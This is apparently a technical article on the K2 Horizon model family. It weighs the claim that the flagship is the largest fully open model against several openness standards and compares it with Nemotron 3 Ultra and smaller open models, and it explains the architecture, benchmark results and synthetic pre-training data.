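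LLM360's original definition, used for Amber and CrystalCoder, is the strictest. It extends to the order of the training data and the optimizer states. The version that the K2 Team applies to K2 Horizon covers only the pre-training data. The difference would hardly have mattered in 2023, when pre-training was nearly all of training, but the newer version leaves out all the data used in K2 Horizon's later training stages.

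| Standard | Requirement | Does K2 Horizon meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Downloadable final weights | Yes, for all six models |
| OSI | Weights under a licence that allows any use | Yes, Apache 2.0 |
| OSI | Code for preparing data, training and running | Yes, going by the November inventory |
| OSI | Data description sufficient for an equivalent system | Probably |
| Openness Framework, Class III | Weights, architecture, documentation | Yes |
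| Openness Framework, Class II | Code for training, testing and running | Yes |
| Openness Framework, Class I | Intermediate checkpoints, data-processing code, paper | Yes |
| Openness Framework, Class I | Training datasets | In part |
| LLM360, 2026 wording | Checkpoints from every stage, logs, code | Yes |
| LLM360, 2026 wording | Pre-training data | Mostly; some public collections and the multilingual text are missing |
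| LLM360, 2023 practice | All training data, in training order | No |
| LLM360, 2023 practice | Optimizer states | Not in the inventory |

Under the OSI definition, the answer is probably yes, because IFM's programs for regenerating the later training data should let others build an equivalent system, and the OSI doesn't require an identical one.

### Should "open" require the data?

Eric Xing argues that it should. "Open source is much more than open weights," he said in a statement that tbreak quoted at the launch, adding that science depends on others being able to see the data and reproduce the result. Similarly, the Free Software Foundation, which has campaigned for software users' rights since 1985, announced in 2024 that it would not call a machine-learning application free unless its training data was free too. It accepted, though, that a developer could have good moral reasons to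 withhold some data, such as medical records.

Publishing a dataset, rather than only describing it, also lets other developers train on it. The Korean company SK Telecom trained a model with a similar name, A.X K2, on about 8.2 trillion tokens. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the model's English web text and code came mainly from two datasets that NVIDIA had released.

Contamination checks are the hardest of these benefits to get any other way. For example, NVIDIA's (2026) model page for Nemotron 3 Ultra lists GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, among the sources from which other models generated practice tasks for pre-training, and reports that the finished model scored 87% on GPQA. NVIDIA describes the sources as training portions of benchmarks, but GPQA's creators published it only as a test, with no training portion. The generated tasks were supposed to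 be new, so this does not prove that test questions ended up in the training text, but it gives outsiders a good reason to search that text. They can do so only where NVIDIA has published it.

The OSI's main argument against requiring the release of training data is legal. Laws that allow a developer to train on copyrighted text often do not allow the developer to redistribute it, and privacy law can restrict the sharing of personal information. A strict rule would exclude models trained on this material, however well their developers documented them. Artificial Analysis (2025) adds competition and safety as reasons for withholding information, and notes that some data may be suitable to train on but not to disclose.

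Privacy problems can also spread when companies reuse datasets. SK Telecom did not reprocess the public datasets it used, on the grounds that their publishers had already dealt with personal information. Any names or addresses a publisher missed could end up in other companies' models too.

As tbreak pointed out, anyone who wants to repeat the training still needs very large computing resources. That is a reason to doubt that publishing the data makes a model reproducible, but a weaker reason not to publish it. A research group can search a single dataset for contamination with much less computing power.

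The legal objections could explain why IFM does not redistribute text that other organisations collected. They are a less convincing reason for withholding the agentic tasks and solutions used in the later stages, since IFM generated much of that material with its own programs.

### Nemotron 3 Ultra

NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Ultra on 4 June 2026. It has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion of them per token, compared with 379 billion and 23.6 billion for K2 Horizon's flagship. MBZUAI's phrase "model release" could refer to the whole family, but all six K2 Horizon models together have only about 467 billion parameters, still fewer than Nemotron 3 Ultra.

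NVIDIA published more than weights. Its page lists six groups of pre-training datasets from its public collection, with a total of about 12 trillion tokens:

| Published group | Tokens |
|---|---|
| English web text (Nemotron-CC) | 9.1 trillion |
| Code from GitHub, including synthetic code | 1.7 trillion |
| Specialised synthetic data and fine-tuning examples | 660 billion |
| Code from web pages | 428 billion |
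| Mathematics from web pages | 133 billion |
| Legal texts and questions | 4.3 billion |

NVIDIA says the full training corpus has 14.8 trillion tokens in 226 datasets, so these groups could account for about four fifths of it. Part of the GitHub collection consists of references to code. Anyone can download a sample, but users need NVIDIA's approval for the remaining code, mathematics and multilingual data. In its inventory, the K2 Team mentions no approval step for IFM's five datasets.

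NVIDIA is inconsistent about how complete the release is. On its page, it promises "our final pre-training and post-training data" in one place and only "major portions" of each in another. The second description is accurate, since the page also lists 14 private datasets. Five belong to other parties, including programming problems from the recruitment-test company HackerRank and a translation database from the language-data company TAUS. The other nine are NVIDIA's own and include logic puzzles and software-repair tasks for reinforcement learning.

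NVIDIA was more open than IFM about post-training, though. It published major portions of the fine-tuning data, along with datasets and environments for reinforcement learning. IFM published the programs that generate such data, but no post-training datasets.

Most of the code is also public. NVIDIA pre-trained the model with Megatron-LM and ran reinforcement learning with NeMo RL and NeMo Gym, all of which others can download. It also provides a recipe for the whole training process, but has not yet published its internal test code for some benchmarks.

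The clearest gap is in the training history. NVIDIA's technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), lists four sets of weights, none of them an intermediate checkpoint: the base model, the post-trained model in two number formats, and a separate model that judged answers during reinforcement learning. NVIDIA saved a checkpoint every 25 billion tokens of a 20-trillion-token run, or about 800 in all, and started side experiments from those at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens. IFM published 68 checkpoints for its flagship and logs for eight of that model's training runs.

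The K2 Team compares its flagship with four "open-weight models" released around the same time, including NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, and acknowledges that the flagship is smaller than most of them. "Open-weight" is an ungenerous label for Nemotron 3 Ultra, since NVIDIA released about 12 trillion tokens of data. In the report's abstract and introduction, the K2 Team calls K2 Horizon fully open but does not repeat the claim that it is the largest.

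### Smaller models with more complete data

Other developers have published more of their data than either IFM or NVIDIA, but for smaller models. Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle, makes the Olmo family, and the Swiss AI Initiative, led by ETH Zurich and EPFL, makes the Apertus family. Artificial Analysis gives both families full marks for access to pre-training and post-training data.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Pre-training data | Post-training data | Intermediate checkpoints |
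|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | Large part, some by approval | Large part | None listed |
| K2 Horizon 375B-A23B | 379 billion | 23.6 billion | Large part | Programs only | 68 |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | Full | Full | Yes |
| K2-V2 | 70 billion | 70 billion | Full | Full | Yes |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 32 billion | 32 billion | Full | Full | Yes |

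BLOOM held a similar title in 2022. BigScience, a volunteer collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, trained the 176-billion-parameter model and published the training code. It released only part of its 1.6 TB text collection, ROOTS, and required users to accept an ethical charter first. BLOOM's licence also bans certain uses, so the OSI concluded that the model would probably meet the Open Source AI Definition only under different terms.

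K2 Horizon's flagship has more than twice as many parameters as BLOOM, but BLOOM is a dense model and has over seven times as many active parameters. The flagship also has fewer active parameters than Apertus 70B, Olmo 3.1 32B and IFM's own K2-V2.

"Largest" could also refer to the computation that went into training. A common estimate is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. For K2 Horizon's flagship, with 23.6 billion active parameters and 17 trillion tokens, this gives about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations. K2-V2 comes to about 5.0 × 10²⁴ and Nemotron 3 Ultra to 6.6 × 10²⁴. The estimate is rough, but the gaps are too large to depend on the details. IFM used about twice as much computation to pre-train K2-V2 as to train the model it advertised as the largest.

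### Independent ratings

Artificial Analysis's Openness Index scores models from 0 to 100. In a 2025 article on *K2-V2*, MBZUAI cited the index as evidence that the model was unusually transparent. K2-V2 and K2 Think V2 share the top score of 89 with several Olmo and Apertus models. K2 Horizon is not among the 15 highest-ranked models. The 15th, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, scores 83.

The index's scoring rules from Artificial Analysis are detailed enough to estimate where K2 Horizon would stand. A model can earn 6 points for the availability of its weights ($A$), 6 for its methods and code ($M$), and 6 for its data. The data score is the average of the scores for pre-training ($P$) and post-training ($Q$), each with a maximum of 6:

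$$\text{Score} = \frac{100}{18}\left(A + M + \frac{P+Q}{2}\right)$$

K2-V2 gets 6 for availability, 6 for methods and 4 for each kind of data, for an overall score of 89. It loses points only because its data licence requires attribution.

K2 Horizon should also get 6 and 6. For pre-training data, a developer gets 2 points for disclosing all the sources and sharing more than a trillion tokens, or 3 for sharing everything. The attribution licence on TxT360-v2 adds 1 point, for a total of 3 or 4. For post-training data, a description without the data earns 1 point and no licence points. The resulting score is 78 or 81, lower than the scores of K2-V2 and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. This is an estimate from the published rules, not a rating by Artificial Analysis.

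The estimate depends on how Artificial Analysis classifies SFT-Reasoning. If it went by the name and counted the dataset as post-training data, the dataset's Apache licence would earn full marks and K2 Horizon's score would be at least 89. A composite score can therefore hide the difference that matters here.

The European Open Source AI Index, which checks models for data, code, documentation and licences, did not cover K2 Horizon at launch because its last update, on 27 August 2026, came a week before IFM released the models. Its entry for *K2* covers the previous model, K2 Think V2, and links to that model's data, weights and training code.

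### Where the claim holds

The claim is false if open weights are enough for a model to count. The models tested in NVIDIA's report include Nemotron 3 Ultra and Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters.

The claim also fails under the standard in MBZUAI's own launch statement, which included the training data. Neither IFM nor NVIDIA published all its training data. If publishing a large part is enough, both releases qualify, and NVIDIA's is bigger. If all of it is required, neither qualifies, and the largest qualifying models in the comparison are Apertus and K2-V2, at 70 billion parameters each. The Model Openness Framework gives much the same result. Both releases lack some of the datasets required for Class I, and K2 Horizon could come first in Class II only if NVIDIA's model were disqualified for its unpublished test code.

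The OSI definition favours IFM more. NVIDIA gives little more than a name for several of its private datasets and marks the models that helped create them as "undisclosed". That may not be enough to build an equivalent system, whereas the K2 Team documents the programs behind its later training data at length. If the OSI accepted K2 Horizon and rejected Nemotron 3 Ultra, the claim would hold for total parameters. The OSI has not published a decision on either.

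IFM's case for having the largest fully open model is strongest under the K2 Team's 2026 version of the LLM360 definition. That version requires training logs and intermediate checkpoints from every stage, neither of which NVIDIA lists, but does not require the mid-training and post-training data that IFM withheld. K2 Horizon's flagship has the most total parameters of the models compared here that meet this definition, provided the missing public and multilingual text does not disqualify it.

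## How are the six models designed?

All six K2 Horizon models are Transformers, the design behind nearly every current language model, and most of their parts are standard. The K2 Team used a different form of normalisation in four of the models and made two changes to attention in the 36B-A4B. The 36B-A4B scores close to the dense 32B with a seventh of the active parameters, but no published experiment tests any of these three changes on its own.

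### Attention and the feed-forward network

Each layer updates the row of numbers that represents a token, called its vector. The attention mechanism multiplies this vector by three matrices of learned weights to produce a query, a key and a value. It then compares the token's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the average of the values under those weights:

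$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, v_s, \qquad a_{t,s} = \operatorname{softmax}_s\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here $q_t$ is the query of token $t$, $k_s$ and $v_s$ are the key and value of token $s$, and $d_k$ is the length of a key, which is 128 in the 7B model. The queries and keys determine how much weight each token gets, and the values are the information that gets weighted. In "Maria put the phone down because it was hot", the weight between "it" and "phone" might be high, and the value of "phone" would then make up much of the output for "it".

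Each layer of the 7B does this 32 times in parallel, in units called heads. Each head has its own queries, but every four heads share one set of keys and values, so each layer has only eight sets. This arrangement, called grouped-query attention, saves memory because the model has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens while it generates text.

The formula above does not account for word order, so the models use rotary positional embedding, a standard method that rotates the queries and keys by angles that depend on each token's position. The score then also reflects the distance between two tokens. The flagship rotates only half of the numbers in each head, while the other five models rotate all of them.

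In the 7B's feed-forward network, two matrices each expand the vector from 4,096 numbers to 12,288. The network passes one result through a function called SiLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. It then multiplies the two results number by number, and a third matrix reduces the product to 4,096 numbers. The three matrices hold 151 million weights per layer, compared with 42 million for attention, so feed-forward networks make up 78% of the 7B's backbone. That is why most mixture-of-experts models divide up the feed-forward network but not attention.

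Attention and the feed-forward network each add their output to the token's vector instead of replacing it. *GatedV* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size before each one processes it.

### Standard parts and borrowed dimensions

Some other developers have moved further from the standard Transformer. Alibaba's largest open model, Qwen3.8, uses ordinary attention in only 23 of its 92 layers, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Qwen3.8* (2026). The other 69 use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones. Kimi K3 uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers, as LMSYS (2026) reported when that model came out. The K2 Team lists no linear attention in K2 Horizon. Long texts therefore take more computation to process, but software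 written for ordinary Transformers needs fewer changes to run the models.

The team copied the number of layers, vector width and head counts for the 3.7B, 7B and 32B models from Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. It copied only these dimensions, whereas the first K2 Think started from a Qwen model's trained weights.

| Model | Layers | Vector width | Query heads | Key/value heads | Feed-forward width | Normalisation groups |
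|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 28 | 1,536 | 32 | 8 | 5,120 | 1 |
| 3.7B | 36 | 2,560 | 32 | 8 | 10,240 | 2 |
| 7B | 36 | 4,096 | 32 | 8 | 12,288 | 4 |
| 32B | 64 | 5,120 | 64 | 8 | 26,624 | 4 |
| 36B-A4B | 48 | 2,560 | 32 | 8 | 6,144 in three dense layers; 768 per expert | 2 |
| 375B-A23B | 61 | 6,144 | 48 | 8 | 16,384 in three dense layers; 1,792 per expert | 1 |

### One token in a layer of the flagship

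The two mixture-of-experts models follow DeepSeekMoE, a design from the Chinese company DeepSeek that combines many small experts with a shared one. Each of the flagship's 58 expert layers receives a token as a vector of 6,144 numbers. Attention first adds information from earlier tokens to this vector, and the router then multiplies it by a 6,144 × 192 matrix to score the experts.

It keeps the eight highest scores and converts them into weights. Each selected expert is a small feed-forward network that expands the vector to 1,792 numbers and returns 6,144. The layer adds up the weighted outputs, together with the output of the shared expert:

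$$y = E_{\text{shared}}(x) + \sum_{i \in \mathcal{K}(x)} p_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the token's vector, $\mathcal{K}(x)$ is the set of eight selected experts, and $p_i(x)$ is the weight of expert $i$. The layer adds $y$ to the token's vector and passes the result to the next layer, which has its own router and 192 experts. Training determines which tokens each expert receives, without anyone assigning subjects to the experts.

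Each expert has 33 million weights. The layer stores 193 experts, or 6.4 billion weights, and uses nine of them, or 297 million weights, for each token. The ordinary feed-forward network in each of the flagship's first three layers has 302 million weights. An expert layer therefore does about as much arithmetic per token as a dense one, but stores 21 times as many weights. The 36B-A4B works the same way on a smaller scale, with 100 routed experts per layer. It uses eight of them, plus a shared expert, for each token.

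### Grouped RMSNorm

Most recent language models normalise vectors with RMSNorm, which divides each number by the root mean square of the whole vector:

$$y_j = \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2 + \epsilon}}$$

Here $d$ is the width of the vector and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A typical output is around 1, but if one number is much larger than the others, its output can approach $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 for the 7B. The K2 Team argues that such large values can make training wide models unstable.

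Grouped RMSNorm splits the vector into equal groups and normalises each one separately, which lowers the limit to the square root of the group size. The 7B has four groups of 1,024 numbers, so its limit is 32.

Suppose that one of the 7B's 4,096 numbers is 100 and all the others are 1. Ordinary RMSNorm turns the 100 into 54 and every other number into 0.54. With four groups, the 100 becomes 30 and the other numbers in its group shrink to 0.30, but those in the remaining three groups stay at 1. Grouping therefore reduces the outlier and confines its effect to a quarter of the vector. However, all four groups come out at the same overall size, so the model loses any information in their size differences. The limit applies only before the learned scaling factor that normally follows RMSNorm. The team leaves this factor out of its formulas.

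The training records don't clearly support the K2 Team's claim that Grouped RMSNorm "substantially improves training stability across a wide range of model scales". The 7B has the lowest limit in the family, yet its pre-training run went back to an earlier checkpoint 43 times, often because of loss spikes. The runs for the other three models with groups did so 1 to 13 times over the same number of steps.

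The flagship has only one group, so its normalisation is ordinary RMSNorm. It is the widest model and has the highest limit, about 78, so by the team's own argument it needed grouping most. The team does not explain why it left grouping out. The flagship's run was also unstable, with 40 rollbacks in less than half as many steps as the 7B's run, which is consistent with the claim that grouping improves stability. But the two runs also differ in size, learning rate and data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of grouping. The limit is mathematically certain, but the benefit for stability is only plausible because the team does not report training the same model with and without groups.

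### Mixture-of-Value Attention

In ordinary attention, a single matrix turns a token's vector into its value: $v_t = x_t W_v$. In the 36B-A4B, MoVA has 64 such matrices in a layer. A router selects four for each token, and the layer mixes their outputs:

$$v_t = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{V}(x_t)} p_i(x_t)\, \mathrm{SiLU}\left(x_t W_v^{(i)}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{V}(x_t)$ is the set of four selected matrices and $p_i(x_t)$ is the weight the router gives to matrix $i$. Queries and keys are unchanged, so the method changes what information a token passes on but not how the model calculates the attention weights.

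The SiLU function is there to make each value matrix a simple nonlinear network, more like the experts in a feed-forward layer. A value matrix on its own is linear, and, as *GatedV* notes, values also enter the attention average linearly once the attention weights are fixed. Without SiLU, mixing four matrices would therefore be the same as using one matrix, $\sum_i p_i W_v^{(i)}$, that changes from token to token.

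Each matrix has 2,560 × 1,024 weights, or 2.6 million. A layer stores about 168 million value weights. It uses 10.5 million of them per token, four times as many as an ordinary value projection uses. The published parameter totals match a design with MoVA in 45 of the 48 layers, the same number that have routed feed-forward networks. In that design, MoVA accounts for about 7.6 billion parameters, or a fifth of the backbone, and about a tenth of the active parameters.

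MoVA uses no extra memory per token of context, because the model stores only the mixed value. It also works with existing fast attention software, since the attention step does not change.

Running the model requires some care with rounding. The router either picks an expert or doesn't, so when two scores are nearly equal, a tiny rounding difference could send a token to a different expert. In training, IFM's software split the router's calculation into two parts and added the results. The SGLang guide gives a setting that reproduces this order of operations, and IFM includes it in its recommended launch command.

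### The softplus gate

The 36B-A4B also has a gate on the output of attention. A gate is a set of multipliers, calculated from the token's own vector, that scales each number in the output separately:

$$\gamma = \phi(XW_\gamma + b_\gamma), \qquad Y = \mathrm{Attn}(X) \odot \gamma$$

$X$ holds the token vectors, $W_\gamma$ and $b_\gamma$ are learned weights, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Gates like this are common, and $\phi$ is usually the sigmoid function, as in *HART* (2026), which describes a model for time series. A sigmoid's value lies between 0 and 1, so the gate can reduce the output of attention but never increase it. At the start of training, the sigmoid's input is close to zero, so the gate cuts the output roughly in half.

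The K2 Team uses the softplus function instead:

$$\mathrm{softplus}(x;\beta) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1+e^{\beta x}\right)$$

Softplus is always positive but has no upper limit. With $\beta = \log 2$, or about 0.69, it equals 1 when $x = 0$, so at first the model behaves as if it had no gate. An input of 2 gives a multiplier of 2.3, and an input of −2 gives 0.3.

The team bases its argument for softplus on a 2023 theorem that gated attention with a single head can do anything that attention with several heads can. The proof requires the gate to equal the ratio between the outputs of the two kinds of attention. This ratio can be greater than 1, which is a good reason to remove the gate's upper limit. However, it can also be negative, and softplus cannot produce negative numbers, so the theorem does not fully justify softplus.

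The K2 Team does not report a comparison of softplus with sigmoid in its own model, so the experimental support is indirect. *SATFormer* (2026) compared six gate functions for a related purpose, mixing a model's early attention values into its later layers. The two bounded functions, sigmoid and tanh, performed worst, and ReLU, which has no upper limit, performed best. However, those models had only 130 million parameters, and the gate acted on a different part of attention.

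### The 36B-A4B against the dense 32B

The best evidence for the 36B-A4B's design comes from comparing it with the 32B. IFM pre-trained both on the same corpus, with the same batch size and number of steps, but the 36B-A4B uses about a seventh as many parameters per token.

During pre-training, the 36B-A4B's loss stayed close to the 32B's but slightly higher. At the end, the 36B-A4B scored 1.2 to 3.7 points lower than the 32B on four tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

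By the end of mid-training, the 36B-A4B led on some tests:

| Test | Subject | 32B (%) | 36B-A4B (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 88.1 | 86.9 | −1.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder general knowledge | 80.3 | 79.5 | −0.8 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 87.6 | 88.9 | +1.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 83.7 | 81.3 | −2.4 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 95.8 | 94.9 | −0.9 |
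| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 92.2 | 92.1 | −0.1 |
| MBPP | Short programming tasks | 91.2 | 92.8 | +1.6 |
| IFEval (average) | Following precise instructions | 89.3 | 90.7 | +1.4 |

IFM then fine-tuned both models on 270 billion tokens, without reinforcement learning, so post-training favours neither. The finished models still have similar scores. The 36B-A4B is ahead on three of the nine measures in the next table, level on one and behind on five. Its largest deficit is 4.0 points, on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where models carry out tasks in a terminal.

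The result shows that a model of this kind can nearly match a dense one with far less computation per token. It does not show how much MoVA contributes, because the two models differ in other ways. The 36B-A4B also has the softplus gate and routed feed-forward networks, which hold most of its parameters. It has fewer layers than the 32B, and its vectors are half as wide. The K2 Team describes the training settings as "identical", but the 36B-A4B's peak learning rate was more than twice the 32B's, in line with the team's rule for scaling the rate to the active parameter count. The two models were also trained on the data in a different order.

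The 3.7B is a closer match in some ways because it has the same vector width as the 36B-A4B and received the same batch of data at every step. After mid-training, the 36B-A4B scored 6.2 points higher on MMLU and 8.0 points higher on GPQA Diamond, with only about a quarter more active parameters. This is good evidence for routing in general, but it doesn't isolate the effect of MoVA either.

A direct test would replace MoVA with an ordinary value matrix and use the saved parameters to add about 28 feed-forward experts to each routed layer, raising the number from 100 to about 128. If that model did as well, MoVA would offer no advantage over adding more ordinary experts.

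### Comparison with other developers' models

The table includes two mixture-of-experts models, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Qwen3.8 27B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Google's Gemma 4 31B are dense. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, run at medium reasoning effort, is the only closed model. All scores are percentages.

| Test | 36B-A4B | 32B | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8 27B | Muse Glimmer 30B | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-5.6 Luna |
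|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-Banking (customer service with tools) | 26.8 | 24.1 | 14.2 | 9.3 | 48.0 | 23.5 | 14.8 | 17.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 58.6 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 44.9 | 79.8 | 51.7 | 43.4 | 53.2 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 38.9 | 37.9 | 39.9 | 35.8 | 44.7 | 43.6 | 43.4 | 45.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.2 | 25.2 | 28.4 | 22.2 | 33.9 | 22.0 | 23.6 | 25.8 |
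| GPQA Diamond | 80.8 | 82.8 | 86.7 | 84.1 | 90.5 | 83.5 | 85.7 | 85.9 |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 0.3 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 66.3 | 68.0 | 71.0 | 66.7 | 77.3 | 80.0 | 68.3 | 72.0 |
| AA-Omniscience, correct answers | 18.8 | 18.2 | 22.6 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 27.0 | 20.0 | 40.7 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 69.2 | 69.7 | 70.3 | 49.5 | 69.7 | 18.1 | 15.0 | 9.1 |

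IFM scored its own models using Artificial Analysis's test procedure and took the other developers' scores in its launch table from Artificial Analysis.

IFM says on the 36B-A4B's download page that the model "outscores" open models up to 15 times its size. The largest of these is Nemotron 3 Ultra, which the 36B-A4B beats on only two of the nine measures, τ³-Banking and Terminal-Bench 2.1. The 36B-A4B does better against Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model closest to it in total and active parameters. It leads that model on six measures, by wide margins on the two agentic ones.

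The dense 32B does poorly against the smaller Qwen3.8 27B, which leads on seven of the nine measures and scores about twice as high on τ³-Banking. The K2 Team reports these scores but does not discuss the gap. It also leaves Qwen3.8 27B out of its table for the 36B-A4B, although that table includes two other dense models of similar size. The claim that the 36B-A4B matches or exceeds dense models with many more active parameters therefore holds against Muse Glimmer and Gemma 4 on some tests, but not against Qwen3.8 27B, the strongest dense model in the team's results.

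The missing reinforcement learning may explain part of the gap. IFM did use it on the 7B, which scores 25.8% on τ³-Banking, slightly above the 32B. The two mid-sized models may therefore be capable of more than their released versions show.

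## What were the models trained on?

IFM pre-trained the 3.7B, 7B, 32B and 36B-A4B models on about 22 trillion tokens, and the flagship on 15.1 trillion tokens of much the same material. The corpus contains web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers, text in 17 languages besides English, and synthetic text. The K2 Team reports that about 10 trillion of the tokens are synthetic and that nearly 17% of the corpus consists of worked problems with explicit reasoning.

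Other models probably wrote more than half of the corpus. The final data mix closely follows an earlier candidate in which four mostly synthetic categories made up 45% of the tokens. That share of the corpus's 22 trillion tokens is 9.9 trillion. The web category also contains model-written text, because IFM added NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC collections to its own web pages. About three quarters of the tokens it kept from those collections are rephrasings, translations, or questions and answers that a model derived from web pages.

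### Web text and code

IFM's own web collection extends TxT360, the corpus behind K2-V2, with two more large crawls, ClueWeb and HPLT. IFM removed duplicates across all the sources, then used three existing classifiers to rate the quality of the resulting 7.75 billion documents, or 6.75 trillion tokens. Each classifier put a document in one of 20 buckets, and IFM used the highest of the three ratings, so a page could reach the top bucket even if only one classifier rated it highly. Even so, the top two buckets hold only 1.9 trillion tokens, 28% of the total. The scarcity of good web text at this scale helps to explain the interest in synthetic data.

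IFM also added a few questions to the end of each top-tier page longer than 300 words, such as how often the letter "g" occurs or which words appear exactly three times. An ordinary program computed the answers, so they are exact and took no GPU time. The questions give the model practice in close reading and counting without adding outside information.

The largest source of code is RefineCode, with about 1.8 trillion tokens available for training. IFM added smaller collections, including 698 billion tokens of synthetic code and 627 billion tokens of instruction data, both from NVIDIA. It removed answers written by Llama models and by the 72B version of Qwen2.5 from the instruction data. These figures are the amounts IFM prepared, and the models may have been trained on some of the text several times and on some of it never.

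### Languages and the tokenizer

Text in other languages makes up about 7% of the pre-training mix. French has the most, with 753 billion tokens available, followed by Arabic with 512 billion and Russian with 100 billion. Bengali, Urdu, Malayalam and Filipino together have 17 billion, less than 1% of the multilingual text, so the models have had little chance to learn them well.

The Arabic text comes mainly from the corpus for the Jais models and includes web pages, books and news. Some of the text in nine languages comes from an NVIDIA dataset, which *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes as synthetic questions and answers translated into 15 languages. IFM kept the languages that its tokenizer supports.

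Arabic has a larger role in the tokenizer. IFM built it with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text into a new token, so common words end up as one token and rare words stay in pieces. The 25.2 GB sample included 9.9 GB of English, 5.9 GB of Arabic and 4.2 GB of code and structured text. The K2 Team wanted the tokenizer to handle Arabic better than general-purpose ones do, since text with fewer tokens per word takes less computation to process, but it gives no measurements for Arabic. When it compared early versions on code, it found that other open models' tokenizers handled Python and the data format JSON more efficiently, so it added more of both to the sample.

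The team describes the result as a 256K vocabulary, although the models' tables have 250,624 entries. The last 256 entries are reserved for special markers, such as those that show where to fill a gap in a program, and 206 of those entries are still unused.

### The synthetic text and its teachers

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, both open-weight models, generated nearly all of IFM's own synthetic pre-training text. The table shows how much text the main pipelines produced.

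| Material | Teacher | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical solutions with reasoning | Qwen3-32B | 800 billion |
| Mathematical solutions with reasoning | GPT-OSS-120B | 424 billion |
| Study guides based on the Qwen3 solutions | GPT-OSS-120B | 566 billion |
| Dialogues based on the Qwen3 solutions | GPT-OSS-120B | 1.5 trillion |
| Tutoring dialogues | GPT-OSS-120B in both roles | 38 billion |
| Programming solutions with reasoning | GPT-OSS-120B | 761 billion |
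| Programming solutions without reasoning | GPT-OSS-120B | 790 billion |
| Answers to instructions with checkable requirements | GPT-OSS-120B | 44 billion |
| Texts grounded in retrieved documents | GPT-OSS-120B | 3.18 trillion |

GPT-OSS-120B wrote about 90% of the tokens in this table. K2 Horizon's pre-training therefore depends heavily on the knowledge and habits of one model.

The mathematics data began with the 250 million problems IFM had already collected for K2-V2. Both teachers attempted them, and IFM discarded solutions that did not finish within about 15,500 tokens. Most of the problems with the longest reasoning involved testing whether a large number is prime or finding its prime factors, whereas the team had expected to find the hardest problems. Such questions made up only 4% of the collection but accounted for 59% of Qwen3's unfinished solutions and 70% of GPT-OSS's. Programs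 that fill in templates generated more than 80% of all the problems, and the K2 Team acknowledges that a better collection is possible.

For the tutoring dialogues, IFM chose 3.6 million problems with long solutions and known answers, leaving out questions about primes. One copy of GPT-OSS played a student who saw only the problem. Another played a tutor who also saw the answer and could ask questions or give hints but not reveal it. The dialogue ended when the tutor accepted the student's attempt. The dialogues were meant to show a solver responding to feedback, but in the median dialogue the student answered only once. Dialogues were longer when the tutor ran at lower reasoning effort. The team has not checked whether the students in these longer dialogues made real mistakes or the tutors failed to recognise correct work.

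IFM had no comparable collection of programming problems, so it used GPT-OSS to write 259 million of them and then solve them with reasoning. IFM saved the longest solutions, another 543 billion tokens, for mid-training.

The largest pipeline started from Quora questions and Natural Questions, a public question collection. A model expanded these into about 6 million deeper questions. For each one, IFM searched an index of 994 million web documents and retrieved the eight best matches in full. GPT-OSS then used these documents to write texts of prescribed kinds, such as a legal memorandum, a lesson plan, a project plan with a fixed budget or an argument from first principles. One published text is a design for a study of whether a well-known price guide affects what people pay for used motorcycles. The pipeline produced 1.1 billion texts, nearly 190 for every question. IFM published this material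 in Pretrain-Behaviors.

### Keeping synthetic text varied

A model that receives the same request many times tends to write similar things. IFM's main remedy was what it calls "diversity knobs", attributes of a request that software sets at random and combines. For a programming task, the knobs include the difficulty, one of 90 application areas, how precisely the request states the problem, and whether it includes examples or starter code. The settings allow 50.3 million combinations. Each task also had to involve one of 1,304 algorithms or data structures, which brings the number of possible requests to

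$$50.3 \times 10^{6} \times 1{,}304 \approx 6.6 \times 10^{10}$$

IFM also put a random snippet of real Python code in each request as inspiration. Tasks about the same algorithm share on average only 1% of their five-word sequences.

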